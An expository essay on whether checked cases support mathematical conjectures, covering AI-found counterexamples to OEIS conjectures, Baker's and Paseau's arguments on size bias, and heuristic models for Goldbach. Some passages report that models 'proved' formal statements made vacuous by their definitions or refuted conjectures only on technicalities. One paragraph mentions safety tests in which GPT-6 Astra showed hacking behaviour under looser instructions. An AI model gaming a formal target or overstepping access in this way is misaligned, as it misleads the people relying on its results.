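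Another conjecture fails at small numbers, but its OEIS sequence doesn't cover the case where it fails. The sequence comes from adding up 1/(*d* + 1) for all the divisors *d* of a number. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that different numbers always give different sums, and that this remains true if the 1 in the denominator is replaced by any other positive integer. The second claim fails when the 1 is replaced by 31. The divisors of 5 are 1 and 5, which then give 1/32 + 1/36 = 17/288. The divisors of 1,829 are 1, 31, 59 and 1,829, which give the same sum, 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1,860 = 17/288.

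Three of the conjectures fail at or next to the square of a prime with a rare property. Two of them, by Ordowski and Amiram Eldar, are about how to recognize primes from sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Both fail at 283,686,649, the square of 16,843, a prime with a rare divisibility property. The third, by another author, fails at 1,194,648, one less than the square of 1,093, a prime that is rare in a different way. Anyone who had thought to try these two primes could have refuted all three conjectures without a long search.

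For a few conjectures, the catalogue also records how far people had checked. One is Sun's conjecture, in OEIS's *A303639*, that every number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, … (the binomial coefficients "2*c* + 1 choose *c*"). It had been verified up to 600 million, but it fails at 800,322,180. The disproof is short because only the first 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use. That leaves 136 pairs, and subtracting both numbers in any pair from 800,322,180 never leaves a sum of two squares.

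Sun had also conjectured in 2009 that, with three exceptions, every odd number above 20 is the sum of a power of 2, seven times a power of 2, and a prime that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6. According to the OEIS entry, checks by Sun and then Qing-Hu Hou covered every odd number below 150 million.

A third conjecture of Sun's failed before the AI work. It concerned sums of two triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, …) and a power of 2, possibly multiplied by 5. According to the OEIS entry, it had passed every check up to 500 million before Giovanni Resta, who was testing it at Sun's request, found counterexamples in 2019.

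Sun (2013), *A232616*, contains a conjecture about how many terms of the list 2 − 1, 4 − 2, 8 − 3, 16 − 4, … are needed to give every possible remainder on division by *n*. The entry has a table of values up to *n* = 10,000 but doesn't record how far anyone had tested the conjecture.

| Sun's conjecture about | Recorded values up to | Fails at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares and two binomial coefficients | 600,000,000 | 800,322,180 | 1.3 |
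| Two triangular numbers and a power of 2, or 5 times one | 500,000,000 | 1,217,712,376 | 2.4 |
| A prime, a power of 2 and 7 times a power of 2 | 150,000,000 | 1,433,987,797 | 9.6 |
| Remainders of 2^*k* − *k* | 10,000 | 550,172 | 55 |

Two other conjectures on Adamczewski's list fail at 236,791 (A046969, about the denominators in a series for the logarithm of the gamma function) and at 69,383 (A261876, about sums of four squares).

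The table can include only failures that someone has found, and a conjecture that first fails at 10^50 is much harder to refute than one that fails early. The table therefore does not show that failures tend to occur just past the point where people stop checking. A conjecture similar to the first one in the table, with the coefficients 1, 2, 6, 20, … in place of 1, 3, 10, 35, …, has no recorded failure. According to the OEIS entry, Jiao-Min Lin verified it up to 10^11, about 125 times the number at which the first conjecture fails.

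### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the formal statement may not be what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski announced the results on a mailing list for OEIS contributors, in a thread titled *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), and within three hours Antti Karttunen reported a false disproof. It concerned his own conjecture, A379240, and the formal statement used a different sequence in place of one in the original. Another reader, D. S. McNeil, pointed out that a model had "refuted" a conjecture about positive whole numbers by using zero as the counterexample.

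Some of the proofs are empty in the same way. One conjecture gives the largest number of regions into which *n* pentagrams can divide the plane. Its formal version contains no pentagrams and defines the number of regions so that it can never exceed the conjectured maximum, so the proof takes a few lines. Of the 76 proofs on Adamczewski's list, two, including this one, depend on such definitions.

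Adamczewski advised readers to be sceptical of any conjecture settled for less than $5. The 53 results missing from the list of the costliest 100 each cost about $3 or less, so the advice applies to them all. But a $5 cutoff can miss faulty conjectures. The faulty version of A379240 is on the list at $6, although a model settled it for less than a dollar in one run.

Tsoukalas and colleagues guarded against such errors by requiring their system to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. They also reviewed their 44 results by hand and found no faulty translations. Sometimes the original wording was at fault. Two of Erdős's problems involved the "density" of a set without specifying which of several kinds. After the DeepMind system settled both under the usual reading, the wording was changed to "lower density" in one and "upper density" in the other,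 and the system also settled those versions.

### 200 conjectures from recent papers

Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026. They drew 200 papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and asked OpenAI models to prove or refute it. If the first model left a conjecture unresolved, they gave it to a second model, along with the first attempt, and then to a third.

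| Attempt | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | |

Each of the 125 proposed solutions was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that produced it, not by experts, and about 105 (84%) passed. Passing is weak evidence that a solution is correct, because the reviewer could share the solver's mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as rates of solved problems.

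Many of the counterexamples may also refute a conjecture only as written, not as intended. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another offered a graph with a single vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample". Mathematicians often state assumptions pages earlier in a paper, or leave them out because every specialist makes them. When a model reviewed the counterexamples that had survived the correctness check, it judged that a significant portion of those from the first two attempts relied on imprecise wording or on cases that the authors had plausibly meant to exclude. It also classed about 60% of them as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would routinely try them.

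The counterexamples from the third attempt were different. The reviewing model classed five of the six as nontrivial modifications of known constructions.

### Why there is still no base rate

Most of the 492 OEIS conjectures remain unsettled, which by itself leaves the share of false ones very uncertain. If we exclude the one disproof and two proofs on Adamczewski's list that are known to be faulty, and accept the rest, at least 23 of the conjectures are false and at least 74 are true. The false share could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. For the other sample, it could be anywhere from 35% to 72.5%, even if every proposed solution is right.

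The unsettled conjectures probably don't resemble the settled ones. In the random sample, counterexamples made up 60% of the solutions in the first attempt, 58% in the second and 35% in the third. The numbers are small, and the models and instructions changed between attempts, but this decline is what one would expect if easy refutations come first. It also fits the OEIS results, where disproofs seem to be concentrated among the cheapest results. A study that stopped early would overstate how many conjectures are false. However, a conjecture that fails only at an enormous number can stay unsettled for a very long time, so the remainder may include false conjectures of the kind that matters most here.

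Neither sample is limited to well-checked conjectures. Some OEIS conjectures had passed hundreds of millions of checks, while one fails in the first case it covers. For 47% of the 492, the catalogue entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Jenne and colleagues note that conjectures in papers include problems that nobody has tried to solve. To find how often well-checked conjectures fail, one would have to keep only conjectures whose verified range is known and compare those with similar ranges.

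The rate also depends on which conjectures are included. Sun proposed 37% of the OEIS set, so its rate partly reflects his habit of publishing bold conjectures about sums of squares and primes. Gemini had also removed the famous problems, which are the most likely to have survived serious attempts at refutation.

Better data may be on the way. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system settled 9 of the 353 formalized Erdős problems they ran it on. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 problems that Erdős posed or studied, that OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026 and that these solved many of the 68 at once. As more problems in such collections are settled, the range of possible values for the share of false conjectures narrows.

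### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known conjecture that has long passed every numerical check but that there is a serious case for doubting. Computers have checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, starting from the lowest, and every one has real part ½. Littlewood thought the hypothesis was false, and his own theorem on counting primes had given him good reason to distrust numerical evidence.

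The case for doubt depended on slow growth, as with the Mertens conjecture. A smooth formula predicts how many zeros there are up to a given height *T*, and the true count wanders above and below it. Some doubters argued that a zero off the line would be likely only where these deviations are large. By a theorem of Atle Selberg, their typical size is about

√(ln ln *T* / 2π²)

which is 0.36 at a height of a million and 0.41 at 3 trillion, roughly where the 12 trillion zeros end. Multiplying the height by 3 million raises the typical deviation by only about 13%. On this view, the trillions of zeros had barely tested the hypothesis.

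The hypothesis nevertheless turned out to be true, as mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026. The argument from slow growth was a sound reason not to rely on the computations, but it was not evidence of a zero off the line. It would therefore also have been a mistake to treat the weakness of the checks as a sign that the hypothesis was false.

The proof also shows that we can infer little from the number of related conjectures that have failed. The Mertens, Pólya and Turán conjectures would each have implied the Riemann hypothesis, and all three were false. But each claimed more than the Riemann hypothesis does, so each could be false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

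Other heavily tested conjectures, including Goldbach's conjecture and the Collatz conjecture, still appear to be open in December 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to more than 10^20. Counting Goldbach and Collatz as successes because no counterexample has been found would assume that well-checked conjectures turn out to be true, which is the question at issue.

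### From a rate to a single claim

Suppose that we did have a reliable rate. Let *f* be the share of conjectures of some kind that are false, before any checking, and let *q* be the chance that a false one would have been caught by the checks made so far. Among the conjectures that pass, the share that are false is then

*f*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *fq*)

If a third of the conjectures are false and the checks catch 90% of the false ones, about 5% of the conjectures that pass are false. If the checks catch none, the share stays at a third.

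The number of checked cases doesn't determine *q*. Checking a few thousand cases would expose most false conjectures that tend to fail early. Checking ten million billion cases hasn't produced a counterexample to the Mertens conjecture, which is false. For a conjecture like Sun's about divisors, *q* depends on whether anyone tried 31 as well as 1. An average over many conjectures mixes these different kinds together, so it is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else about a conjecture, but a poor guide once we know what might make it fail and whether the checks came near that.

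A failure rate for AI models that had passed their safety tests would have the same limits. It would help a developer choose a starting estimate for the next model, provided that someone had tracked every model that passed and not only those that later made news. But the developer could not use it to determine whether that model's tests could have exposed the failure that matters. In the hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra, runs with looser wording about internet access were far more likely to expose the behaviour than runs with strict wording, though the numbers of runs were almost equal.

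## Do checked cases support a general claim at all?

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that checked cases on their own give no reason to believe a conjecture about all numbers. On that view, the two billion billion confirmed cases of Goldbach's conjecture are no evidence for it unless we know something else about it. In 2024 he argued that checked cases do count as evidence, and that the smallest numbers are unusually good evidence. Both arguments start from the fact that everyone who checks such a conjecture checks small numbers.

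### Frege on the number series

David Hume noticed that inferences from experience assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and he asked what could justify this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls it the Uniformity Principle. John Stuart Mill held that people learn the laws of arithmetic by induction from experience. The German logician Gottlob Frege disagreed in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), arguing that numbers lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere.

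He argues that positions in the number series are not interchangeable, using examples from Leibniz. An even number splits into two equal parts and an odd number doesn't, 3 and 6 are triangular numbers, 4 and 9 are squares, and 8 is a cube. By contrast, one place or moment is as good as another for an experiment, so one that works here today should work elsewhere tomorrow if the conditions are the same.

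Frege also contrasts numbers with the animals of a species. The definition of a species supplies many properties that its members share, so someone generalizing about the species can start from those. It is hard to name even one property shared by all numbers that doesn't itself need a proof. He compares generalizing about numbers to drilling a borehole in which the temperature has risen steadily with depth, even though the drill passed through very different layers of rock. We can learn nothing about the deeper layers from the borehole alone.

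Frege was writing about basic laws, such as the laws of addition, and he asked the reader to imagine that nobody had yet accepted any general truth about numbers. Mathematicians who check a conjecture today know many such truths, so his objection doesn't apply to them without further argument.

### Baker's argument against checked cases

Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, supplied that argument. He had no quarrel with induction in science, only with induction in arithmetic. His reasoning has five steps:

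1. Every case that anyone can check involves a *minute* number, meaning one that people can write in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents.
2. Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and nobody can ever sample them.
3. Size makes a difference to the properties of numbers.
4. Any sample of checked cases is therefore biased.
5. Checked cases therefore carry no weight.

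The bias in step 4 is called *size bias* because every number anyone can check is small compared with almost all numbers. Baker thinks the argument needs more than the fact that there are infinitely many numbers, since scientific laws may also cover infinitely many cases. A lack of uniformity among numbers would not be enough either, because researchers can compensate by choosing a varied sample. But they cannot include numbers that are too large to check.

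As evidence for step 3, he compares the numbers from 200 to 300 with the hundred numbers just above ten billion. No number in the lower group has more than eight prime factors, but some in the upper group do. Primes and squares are also more common in the lower group.

Some critics reply that scientists have a biased sample too, since everything they observe is relatively close to us in space and time. Baker answers that we have no reason to think matter behaves differently because it is far away, whereas we know that large numbers differ from small ones. This seems right, but his argument depends on a difference between minute numbers and the rest, and his evidence for step 3 only compares minute numbers with each other.

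In 2007 Baker had one possible example of such a difference, Gauss's conjecture that π(*x*) always stays below li(*x*). The example required the Riemann hypothesis to be false, and it stopped working even on that assumption in 2010, when mathematicians showed that the first failure comes at or below a number near 10^316. That number is minute, and so is the bound on the first failure of the Mertens conjecture. Late failures like these show that the numbers people have checked can be misleading, but they don't show that minute numbers as a whole are.

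### Three reasons to distrust small numbers

Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, distinguishes three reasons people may have for distrusting evidence from small numbers in arithmetic, and compares them to worries about a vaccine that worked in trials conducted only on children under ten.

| Kind of sceptic | Objection to a sample of small numbers | Counterpart in the vaccine trial |
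|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Larger numbers are always better evidence | Would always rather test someone older |
| Small-number | Small numbers are peculiar | Would test any group except young children |
| Unrepresentative-sample | Any narrow range of sizes is a poor sample | Would test a mixture of ages |

To see how they differ, suppose that "small" means below 10^100 and that someone checks ten billion cases between 2 × 10^100 and 3 × 10^100. The small-number sceptic has no objection. The unrepresentative-sample sceptic still objects, because all the cases come from one range. The comparative sceptic prefers this sample to one of smaller numbers, but would prefer a sample of even larger numbers. Paseau thinks Baker's position in 2007 was closest to the unrepresentative-sample sceptic's.

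One of Paseau's challenges is to the comparative sceptic, who thinks that larger numbers are better evidence. If the strength of the evidence is measured from 0 to 1, and every additional confirmed case raises it at least slightly, it must eventually level off. For any amount, however small, there is a point after which all further checks together add less than that amount, even if the numbers checked are very large. Paseau takes this to refute the sceptic's view.

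However, the challenge doesn't show that small numbers are special. If someone checked the numbers in a different order, the evidence would still level off, and most of the credit would go to the numbers they checked early.

A stronger challenge uses probabilities. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the conjecture holds for 0, *p*₁ the chance that it holds for 1 if it holds for 0, and so on, each time assuming that it holds for all smaller numbers. The chance that the whole conjecture is true is then

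*p*₀ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

If larger numbers are always more likely to be exceptions, as the comparative sceptic might say, these factors keep getting smaller and their product, the probability that the conjecture is true, is zero. No finite number of checks could then raise it. For the product to be above zero, the factors must approach 1 quickly. In Paseau's example, they start at about 0.79, 0.93 and 0.97, and the conjecture has a 71% chance of being true.

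The small-number sceptic's position is somewhat stronger. The numbers can be divided into consecutive blocks, with the small numbers as the first block. If confirming the conjecture for the whole first block would raise its probability only from 0.700 to 0.701, the chance that this block contains no exception is 0.700/0.701, or about 99.86%. At most 248 other blocks can be more likely to contain an exception, because more than that would put the conjecture's overall probability below 0.7. There are infinitely many blocks, so the small numbers are among the most likely places for an exception, which is a problem for a sceptic who thinks they are too easy a test.

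Paseau concludes that anyone who distrusts small numbers as evidence should distrust them for being unrepresentative. Such a sceptic can treat all blocks of numbers alike and say that we learn little from any one of them until we have checked several.

These calculations apply only to people who give the conjecture some chance of being true. Ingham's argument about aligned waves gave mathematicians reason to expect that the Mertens conjecture fails somewhere, and someone convinced by it would be right to give the conjecture no chance. The blocks also don't have to be equal in size, as Paseau notes. A small-number sceptic could put every number between 10^16 and the bound on the first Mertens failure into a single block and call it the riskiest. The small numbers could still be the second-riskiest block, but checking them would miss the exception.

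### Baker's reversal

Baker withdrew his conclusion in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024). He still thinks samples of small numbers are biased, but no longer thinks the bias makes them worthless. Suppose someone proposes an upper limit on human strength, tests 1,000 professional athletes, and finds none who exceed it. The sample is biased, but it supports the limit better than a random sample of 1,000 people would, because athletes are more likely to exceed it.

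Baker replaces the minute numbers with a much smaller group, the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which he calls *tiny*. He argues that tiny numbers resemble the athletes in three ways.

Tiny numbers have a wider range of *significant properties* than large ones, such as being prime, square or perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). Baker uses "significant", without a precise definition, for properties that appear in important theorems and have systematic links to one another. Most of these properties become rarer as numbers grow. Above 250,000, for example, there are runs of 1,000 consecutive numbers with no squares. If a large number is an exception to a general claim because it has some significant property, a tiny number with the same property should be an exception too.

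Baker compares this to growth charts for babies. A sample from New York City in the 1930s would not have been typical of the United States, but it might have served doctors better than a sample from the rural Midwest, because it would have included families from many more backgrounds.

He overstates how quickly this variety disappears. He suggests that a run of 1,000 numbers is very unlikely to contain a prime not far beyond the tiny numbers. But near 10^15, about one number in 35 is prime, so a typical run of 1,000 contains almost 30 primes.

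Tiny numbers also include most *boundary cases*, the smallest numbers with a given property, where general claims often fail. For example, Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest even number, because 2 is not the sum of two primes.

Finally, tiny numbers are more likely to combine significant properties in rare ways. Only 0, 1 and 144 are both squares and Fibonacci numbers (the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …, in which each number is the sum of the previous two). Baker expects such oddities to be a good place to look for exceptions. An example that he doesn't mention involves 144. Euler conjectured that, for *n* above 2, fewer than *n* *n*th powers can never add up to an *n*th power. As MacCartney (1990), in *On the Use of Pseudo-Empirical Induction in Mathematics*, recounts, Lander and Parkin disproved this in 1966 with

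27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

All five numbers are small, but the conjecture survived for about two centuries because the right combination was hard to find.

Baker also points out that mathematicians nearly always start from the smallest numbers, even when they could easily test a random thousand below a million. If size bias weakened the evidence, he argues, they would try to reduce it. This argument is not very persuasive because, as he admits, small numbers are easier to calculate with and many calculations have to proceed in order.

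We can't use the integer-sequence catalogue to judge how good tiny numbers are at exposing false conjectures, because it leaves out guesses that failed early and were never published. So although only four of the 20 specific counterexamples that AI models found there were below 10,000, this isn't good evidence against him.

Baker's new claim is only that passing on all the tiny numbers gives a conjecture real support, perhaps enough to justify looking for a proof, but not enough to settle the matter. Checking just the first few numbers is not sufficient. For example, "every odd number is prime or a square" holds up to 13 and fails at 15. He also excludes two kinds of conjecture. Some have too few cases among the tiny numbers. The claim that every perfect number is even, for example, has only three cases there (6, 28 and 496). Others are more likely to fail at larger numbers. One example is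 the claim that no number is the sum of two cubes in three different ways, because larger numbers have more cubes below them. It first fails at 87,539,319.

### What makes a test severe

Baker says that tiny numbers test a conjecture severely. The best-known definition of a *severe test* comes from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. A claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would very probably have produced results that agreed less well if the claim were false. Looking at a raven can test whether all ravens are black, because the raven might turn out to be white. Looking at a white shoe meets only the first condition, because the shoe is consistent with the claim but could not have shown it to be false.

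How severe a test is therefore depends on the claim as well as the cases. The same thousand numbers can test one conjecture severely and another hardly at all. Examples include a conjecture that survived and one that failed only after many cases had passed.

The *ternary Goldbach conjecture* says that every odd number from 7 upward is the sum of three primes. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that it holds for all sufficiently large odd numbers. One of the first explicit values for "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), which has about 6.8 million digits. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved the whole conjecture.

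The only way to write 7 as a sum of three primes is 2 + 2 + 3, whereas large odd numbers have an enormous number of ways, and a proved formula describes how the count grows. If the conjecture had been false, the exception would probably have been a small number, so checks of small numbers deserved weight even before Helfgott's proof.

In 2007 Baker already accepted that special knowledge about a conjecture can make its small cases more informative, as it does for the original Goldbach conjecture. He credited that knowledge rather than the cases, but the two have to be combined. Vinogradov's theorem doesn't settle whether the conjecture holds for 7, 9 or 10,001, so somebody has to check those numbers or find a proof that covers them.

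Baker's main example is Pólya's conjecture that, up to any limit above 1, numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Pólya checked it up to 1,500, which includes all the tiny numbers. Baker reasonably maintains that this justified Pólya in looking for a proof, and that evidence can support a conjecture that turns out to be false.

In one sense, the small numbers were even a real test of Pólya's conjecture. The even kind leads at 1, which is why the conjecture starts at 2. The two kinds are then tied at 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26 and 40, and a lead for the even kind at any of these points would have refuted the conjecture. If numbers of the even kind had been generally more common, checking a few hundred cases would probably have been enough to show it.

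The conjecture fails because waves that usually cancel line up near 906 million. Even if Pólya had known this, he would have expected the first 1,500 cases to look much as they did. The special properties of individual numbers don't help either, because the conjecture is about a running count in which every number, perfect square or not, adds one to one side or the other. Pólya's check was therefore almost no test for a late alignment of waves, though it was a severe test for a general excess of the even kind.

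Baker could say that Pólya's conjecture is among those more likely to fail at larger numbers. That became much easier to see in 1942, when Ingham explained how the waves could line up. The same 1,500 cases therefore deserved less weight after 1942 than in 1919.

### Support without proof

George Pólya thought a good deal about such evidence, and in 1954 he published two volumes on what he called plausible reasoning. His basic pattern is that a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true. Call the conjecture *A* and the consequence *B*. If *A* implies *B*, the rules of probability give

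P(*A* given *B*) = P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*)

so a surprising consequence raises the probability of *A* more than an expected one does. This agrees with Mayo's requirement: if a false conjecture would probably have passed the same checks, passing them hardly raises the probability.

One of Pólya's favourite examples is Euler's work on the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, whose denominators are the squares. Euler concluded that the sum is π²/6, using a method he knew was not rigorous. This matched the sum's numerical value to seven decimal places, and a similar method reproduced a result that mathematicians had already proved. Euler said he was convinced, and later found a proof. The second check was valuable because it tested the method on a different problem, which calculating more decimal places of the same sum would not have done.

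Franklin holds in *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics* that evidence supports a conjecture to an objective degree, regardless of what anyone feels, though we may be unable to put a number on that degree. He points out that mathematicians act on judgements of this support all the time. A supervisor choosing a problem for a doctoral student has to judge which unproved statements are likely to be true and provable within three years, and some supervisors are consistently better at this than others.

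Franklin argues that a mathematical statement can have a probability between 0 and 1, even though a true one could not have been false. His reason is that two statements can be connected in more than one way. Before anyone had a proof, people could measure many triangles with equal sides, find that the angles were equal too, and reasonably expect the same of the next one. The later proof added a stronger connection between equal sides and equal angles without making the earlier reasoning a mistake.

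Franklin makes two replies to Baker's 2007 argument. The first is that small numbers may be a good guide to the next number someone checks, even if they are a poor guide to all numbers. The second is that biased evidence can still provide some support. If every swan seen in Europe is white, that is some reason to think that all swans are white. The first reply seems right, and it matters for any claim that goes only a little beyond the tested cases. The swan example helps him less, because Australia has black swans.

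Franklin's longest example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote. The number of zeros known to lie on the critical line grew from 15 in 1903 to ten trillion in 2004. Franklin also considered other evidence for the hypothesis. G. H. Hardy had proved that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, Harald Bohr and Edmund Landau that almost all lie very close to it, and André Weil that a similar hypothesis holds for a related family of functions. Franklin weighed Littlewood's theorem on counting primes against this evidence. The mathematician Harold Edwards thought that, given this theorem, the computed zeros were no evidence for the hypothesis at all. Franklin considered that too strong, though he agreed that there might be a very large counterexample.

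According to MacCartney, Edwards was also unimpressed by the evidence for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 with help from Richard Taylor. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Edwards had doubted two true statements, but this doesn't show that he misjudged the numerical evidence, because a true conjecture passes every correct check, including checks that a false one would also have passed.

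### Can checked cases give knowledge?

Paseau (2023) argues in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* that, in the best cases, evidence without a proof is enough to know that a conjecture is true. Most mathematicians would disagree and say that nobody knows this until someone proves the conjecture.

Paseau argues by surveying how philosophers have defined knowledge. Some definitions require a justified true belief, others a belief that comes from a reliable process, and others a belief that the person could not easily have held if it were false. He finds no leading definition that accepts proofs but rules out all other evidence. Some, such as the definition that requires facts to cause our beliefs, weren't meant to cover mathematics. Paseau rightly admits that the survey is not conclusive. Philosophers may have failed to mention proof simply because they were thinking about everyday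 objects such as tables and barns.

Lotteries pose a more serious problem. If you hold one ticket out of a billion, you have excellent reason to believe it will lose, but most philosophers would say you don't know it will. High probability is therefore not enough for knowledge. Paseau replies that good mathematical evidence for a conjecture would have been different if the conjecture were false, whereas your evidence about the ticket would be the same even if it were the winner.

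Some conjectures would have failed the checks if they were false. For example, if some even number near a million were not the sum of two primes, the computer searches would have found it. But Gauss's conjecture about π(*x*) and li(*x*) is false and has still passed every exact computation. Paseau suggests that if the Riemann hypothesis were false, we would not have the evidence that we do. The doubters denied this about the computed zeros.

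So checking cases might give us knowledge of a general claim if any exception would almost certainly have appeared among them. If an exception could easily have fallen outside the cases checked, someone who believes the claim is in much the same position as the ticket holder, no matter how many cases they have verified.

### Where would an exception appear?

Whether biased cases count depends on whether exceptions would be likely to show up among them. Any exception to the ternary Goldbach conjecture was likely to be among small numbers, but the exceptions to Pólya's conjecture were not. We need to know something about the particular conjecture to tell whether small numbers are a good test, and a general rule about induction can't supply that knowledge. The philosopher John Norton, whose slogan is "All induction is local," defends a similar view of induction in general in *The Material Theory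 of Induction* (2021).

There is still dispute over how much checked cases support a general claim when nobody knows where an exception would be. Baker first answered that they give no support, and later that a claim gains some support from holding for tiny numbers. The later answer seems better for conjectures about the properties of individual numbers, where a false claim often fails early. It is of little use for conjectures about running totals.

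Checked cases can also differ from the rest in ways other than size. Paseau considers the standard axioms of set theory, from which nobody has derived a contradiction in more than a hundred years. All the proofs that people have written are short, but it isn't clear that length matters. But if you distrust one particular axiom, proofs that never use it should do little to reassure you, however many or long they are.

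The conditions in a test suite are also a biased sample, because testers choose conditions they can think of and have the resources to run. The corresponding question is whether a model that would fail somewhere in real use would probably have failed in at least one of those conditions.

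## When does a theory make the checked cases count for more?

Most mathematicians are extremely confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true, mainly because a theory predicts how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes, and tables match its predictions. The two billion billion confirmed cases are a weaker reason. Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that people who knew only about those cases would probably think the conjecture true but allow for a very large counterexample.

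### Treating primes as random

A *heuristic model* is a simplified, usually probabilistic picture that predicts whether a mathematical pattern should hold without proving it. The best-known one for primes is Harald Cramér's 1936 model, which builds a random set by including each whole number *n* from 3 upward with probability 1/ln *n*, independently of the others (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019, *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*). The primes themselves are not random, but anything that is almost certain to be true of the random set is a reasonable guess about them.

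We can apply the model to Goldbach's conjecture by writing an even number *n* as *a* + *b*. There are about *n* ways to choose *a*, and the chance that both *a* and *b* are prime is about 1/(ln *n*)², so the expected number of prime pairs is about *n*/(ln *n*)². This counts 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 separately, so the expected number of different prime pairs is about half that. If the pairs are independent, the chance that none of them consists of two primes is about e^(−*n*/(2(ln *n*)²)).

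| Even number *n* | Expected pairs of primes | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 3 × 10^−26 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,600 | 10^−1138 |
| 4 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^15 | e^(−1.1 × 10^15) |

Infinitely many even numbers lie beyond the last row, but their chances of being exceptions shrink so quickly that the total is less than 2,000 times the last figure. *Goldbach Conjecture* (2025) uses a similar sum to estimate that the chance of any exception beyond the verified range is below e^(−10^15), which is a decimal point followed by more than 400 trillion zeros.

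The model gives 100 a 9% chance of being an exception, so small numbers like 100 have to be checked. Above 10,000 it gives practically no chance of any exception, and a computer can check the numbers up to there in a moment. Tomás Oliveira e Silva's *Goldbach conjecture verification* documents the full search, which used about 782 years of processor time and reached 4 × 10^18 in 2012. Bhowmik and Grimmelt (2026) still give that limit in *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem*. If the model is right, nearly all of that processor time was spent on numbers that were almost certain not to be exceptions.

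The faster the expected number of successes grows, the safer the unchecked cases are. Near a billion, the model predicts more than a million Goldbach pairs. For sums of a prime and two powers of 2, it predicts only a few dozen, because there are so few powers of 2, and the number grows only like ln *n*. *Probability and Number Theory*, a mailing-list post, mentions a pattern of this kind that first fails at 1,117,175,145. Sun's conjecture about a prime, a power of 2 and seven times a power of 2 had the same slow growth, and it failed at 1.4 billion.

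### Testing the model itself

The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer for odd numbers. Every prime except 2 is odd, so an odd number is the sum of two primes only if subtracting 2 leaves a prime. Near 4 × 10^18, about 95% of odd numbers are not the sum of two primes, yet Cramér's model gives each of them the same tiny chance of being an exception as an even number. The figure e^(−10^15) is therefore the probability of an exception to Goldbach's conjecture only if the model has left out nothing important, and that assumption is the main source of doubt.

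Bhowmik and Grimmelt show how to repair the model. First discard the multiples of small primes, then raise the chance for the numbers that remain. The repaired model gives a formula that G. H. Hardy and Littlewood proposed about a century ago. For even *n*, the number of ways, counting both orders, should be about

1.32 × *n*/(ln *n*)² × (a factor of (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 2) for each odd prime *p* that divides *n*)

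The factor for 3 is 2, so even multiples of 3 should be the sum of two primes in about twice as many ways as other even numbers. If *n* is a multiple of 3, subtracting a prime other than 3 never leaves a multiple of 3. For other even *n*, subtracting a prime leaves a multiple of 3 about half the time, and those attempts fail. The effect already shows in small numbers. For example, 102 is the sum of two primes in eight ways, compared with six for 100 and five for 104.

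Oliveira e Silva compares the true counts with a refined version of the formula. For even numbers up to 10 billion, the formula is never off by more than 40,150. Even numbers near the top of that range each have at least about 27 million ways, so the error there is at most 0.15%. Up to about 1.1 trillion, the largest error is 401,900, and numbers near the top have at least two billion ways, so the error there is at most about 0.02%.

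Gowers gives two reasons why such agreement is much more impressive than a list of successes. First, it confirms a more general claim, that the random model works, which could have failed in many more places. Second, the predictions are precise, so they could easily have been wrong. In Mayo's terms, the tables are a much more severe test than the yes-or-no checks.

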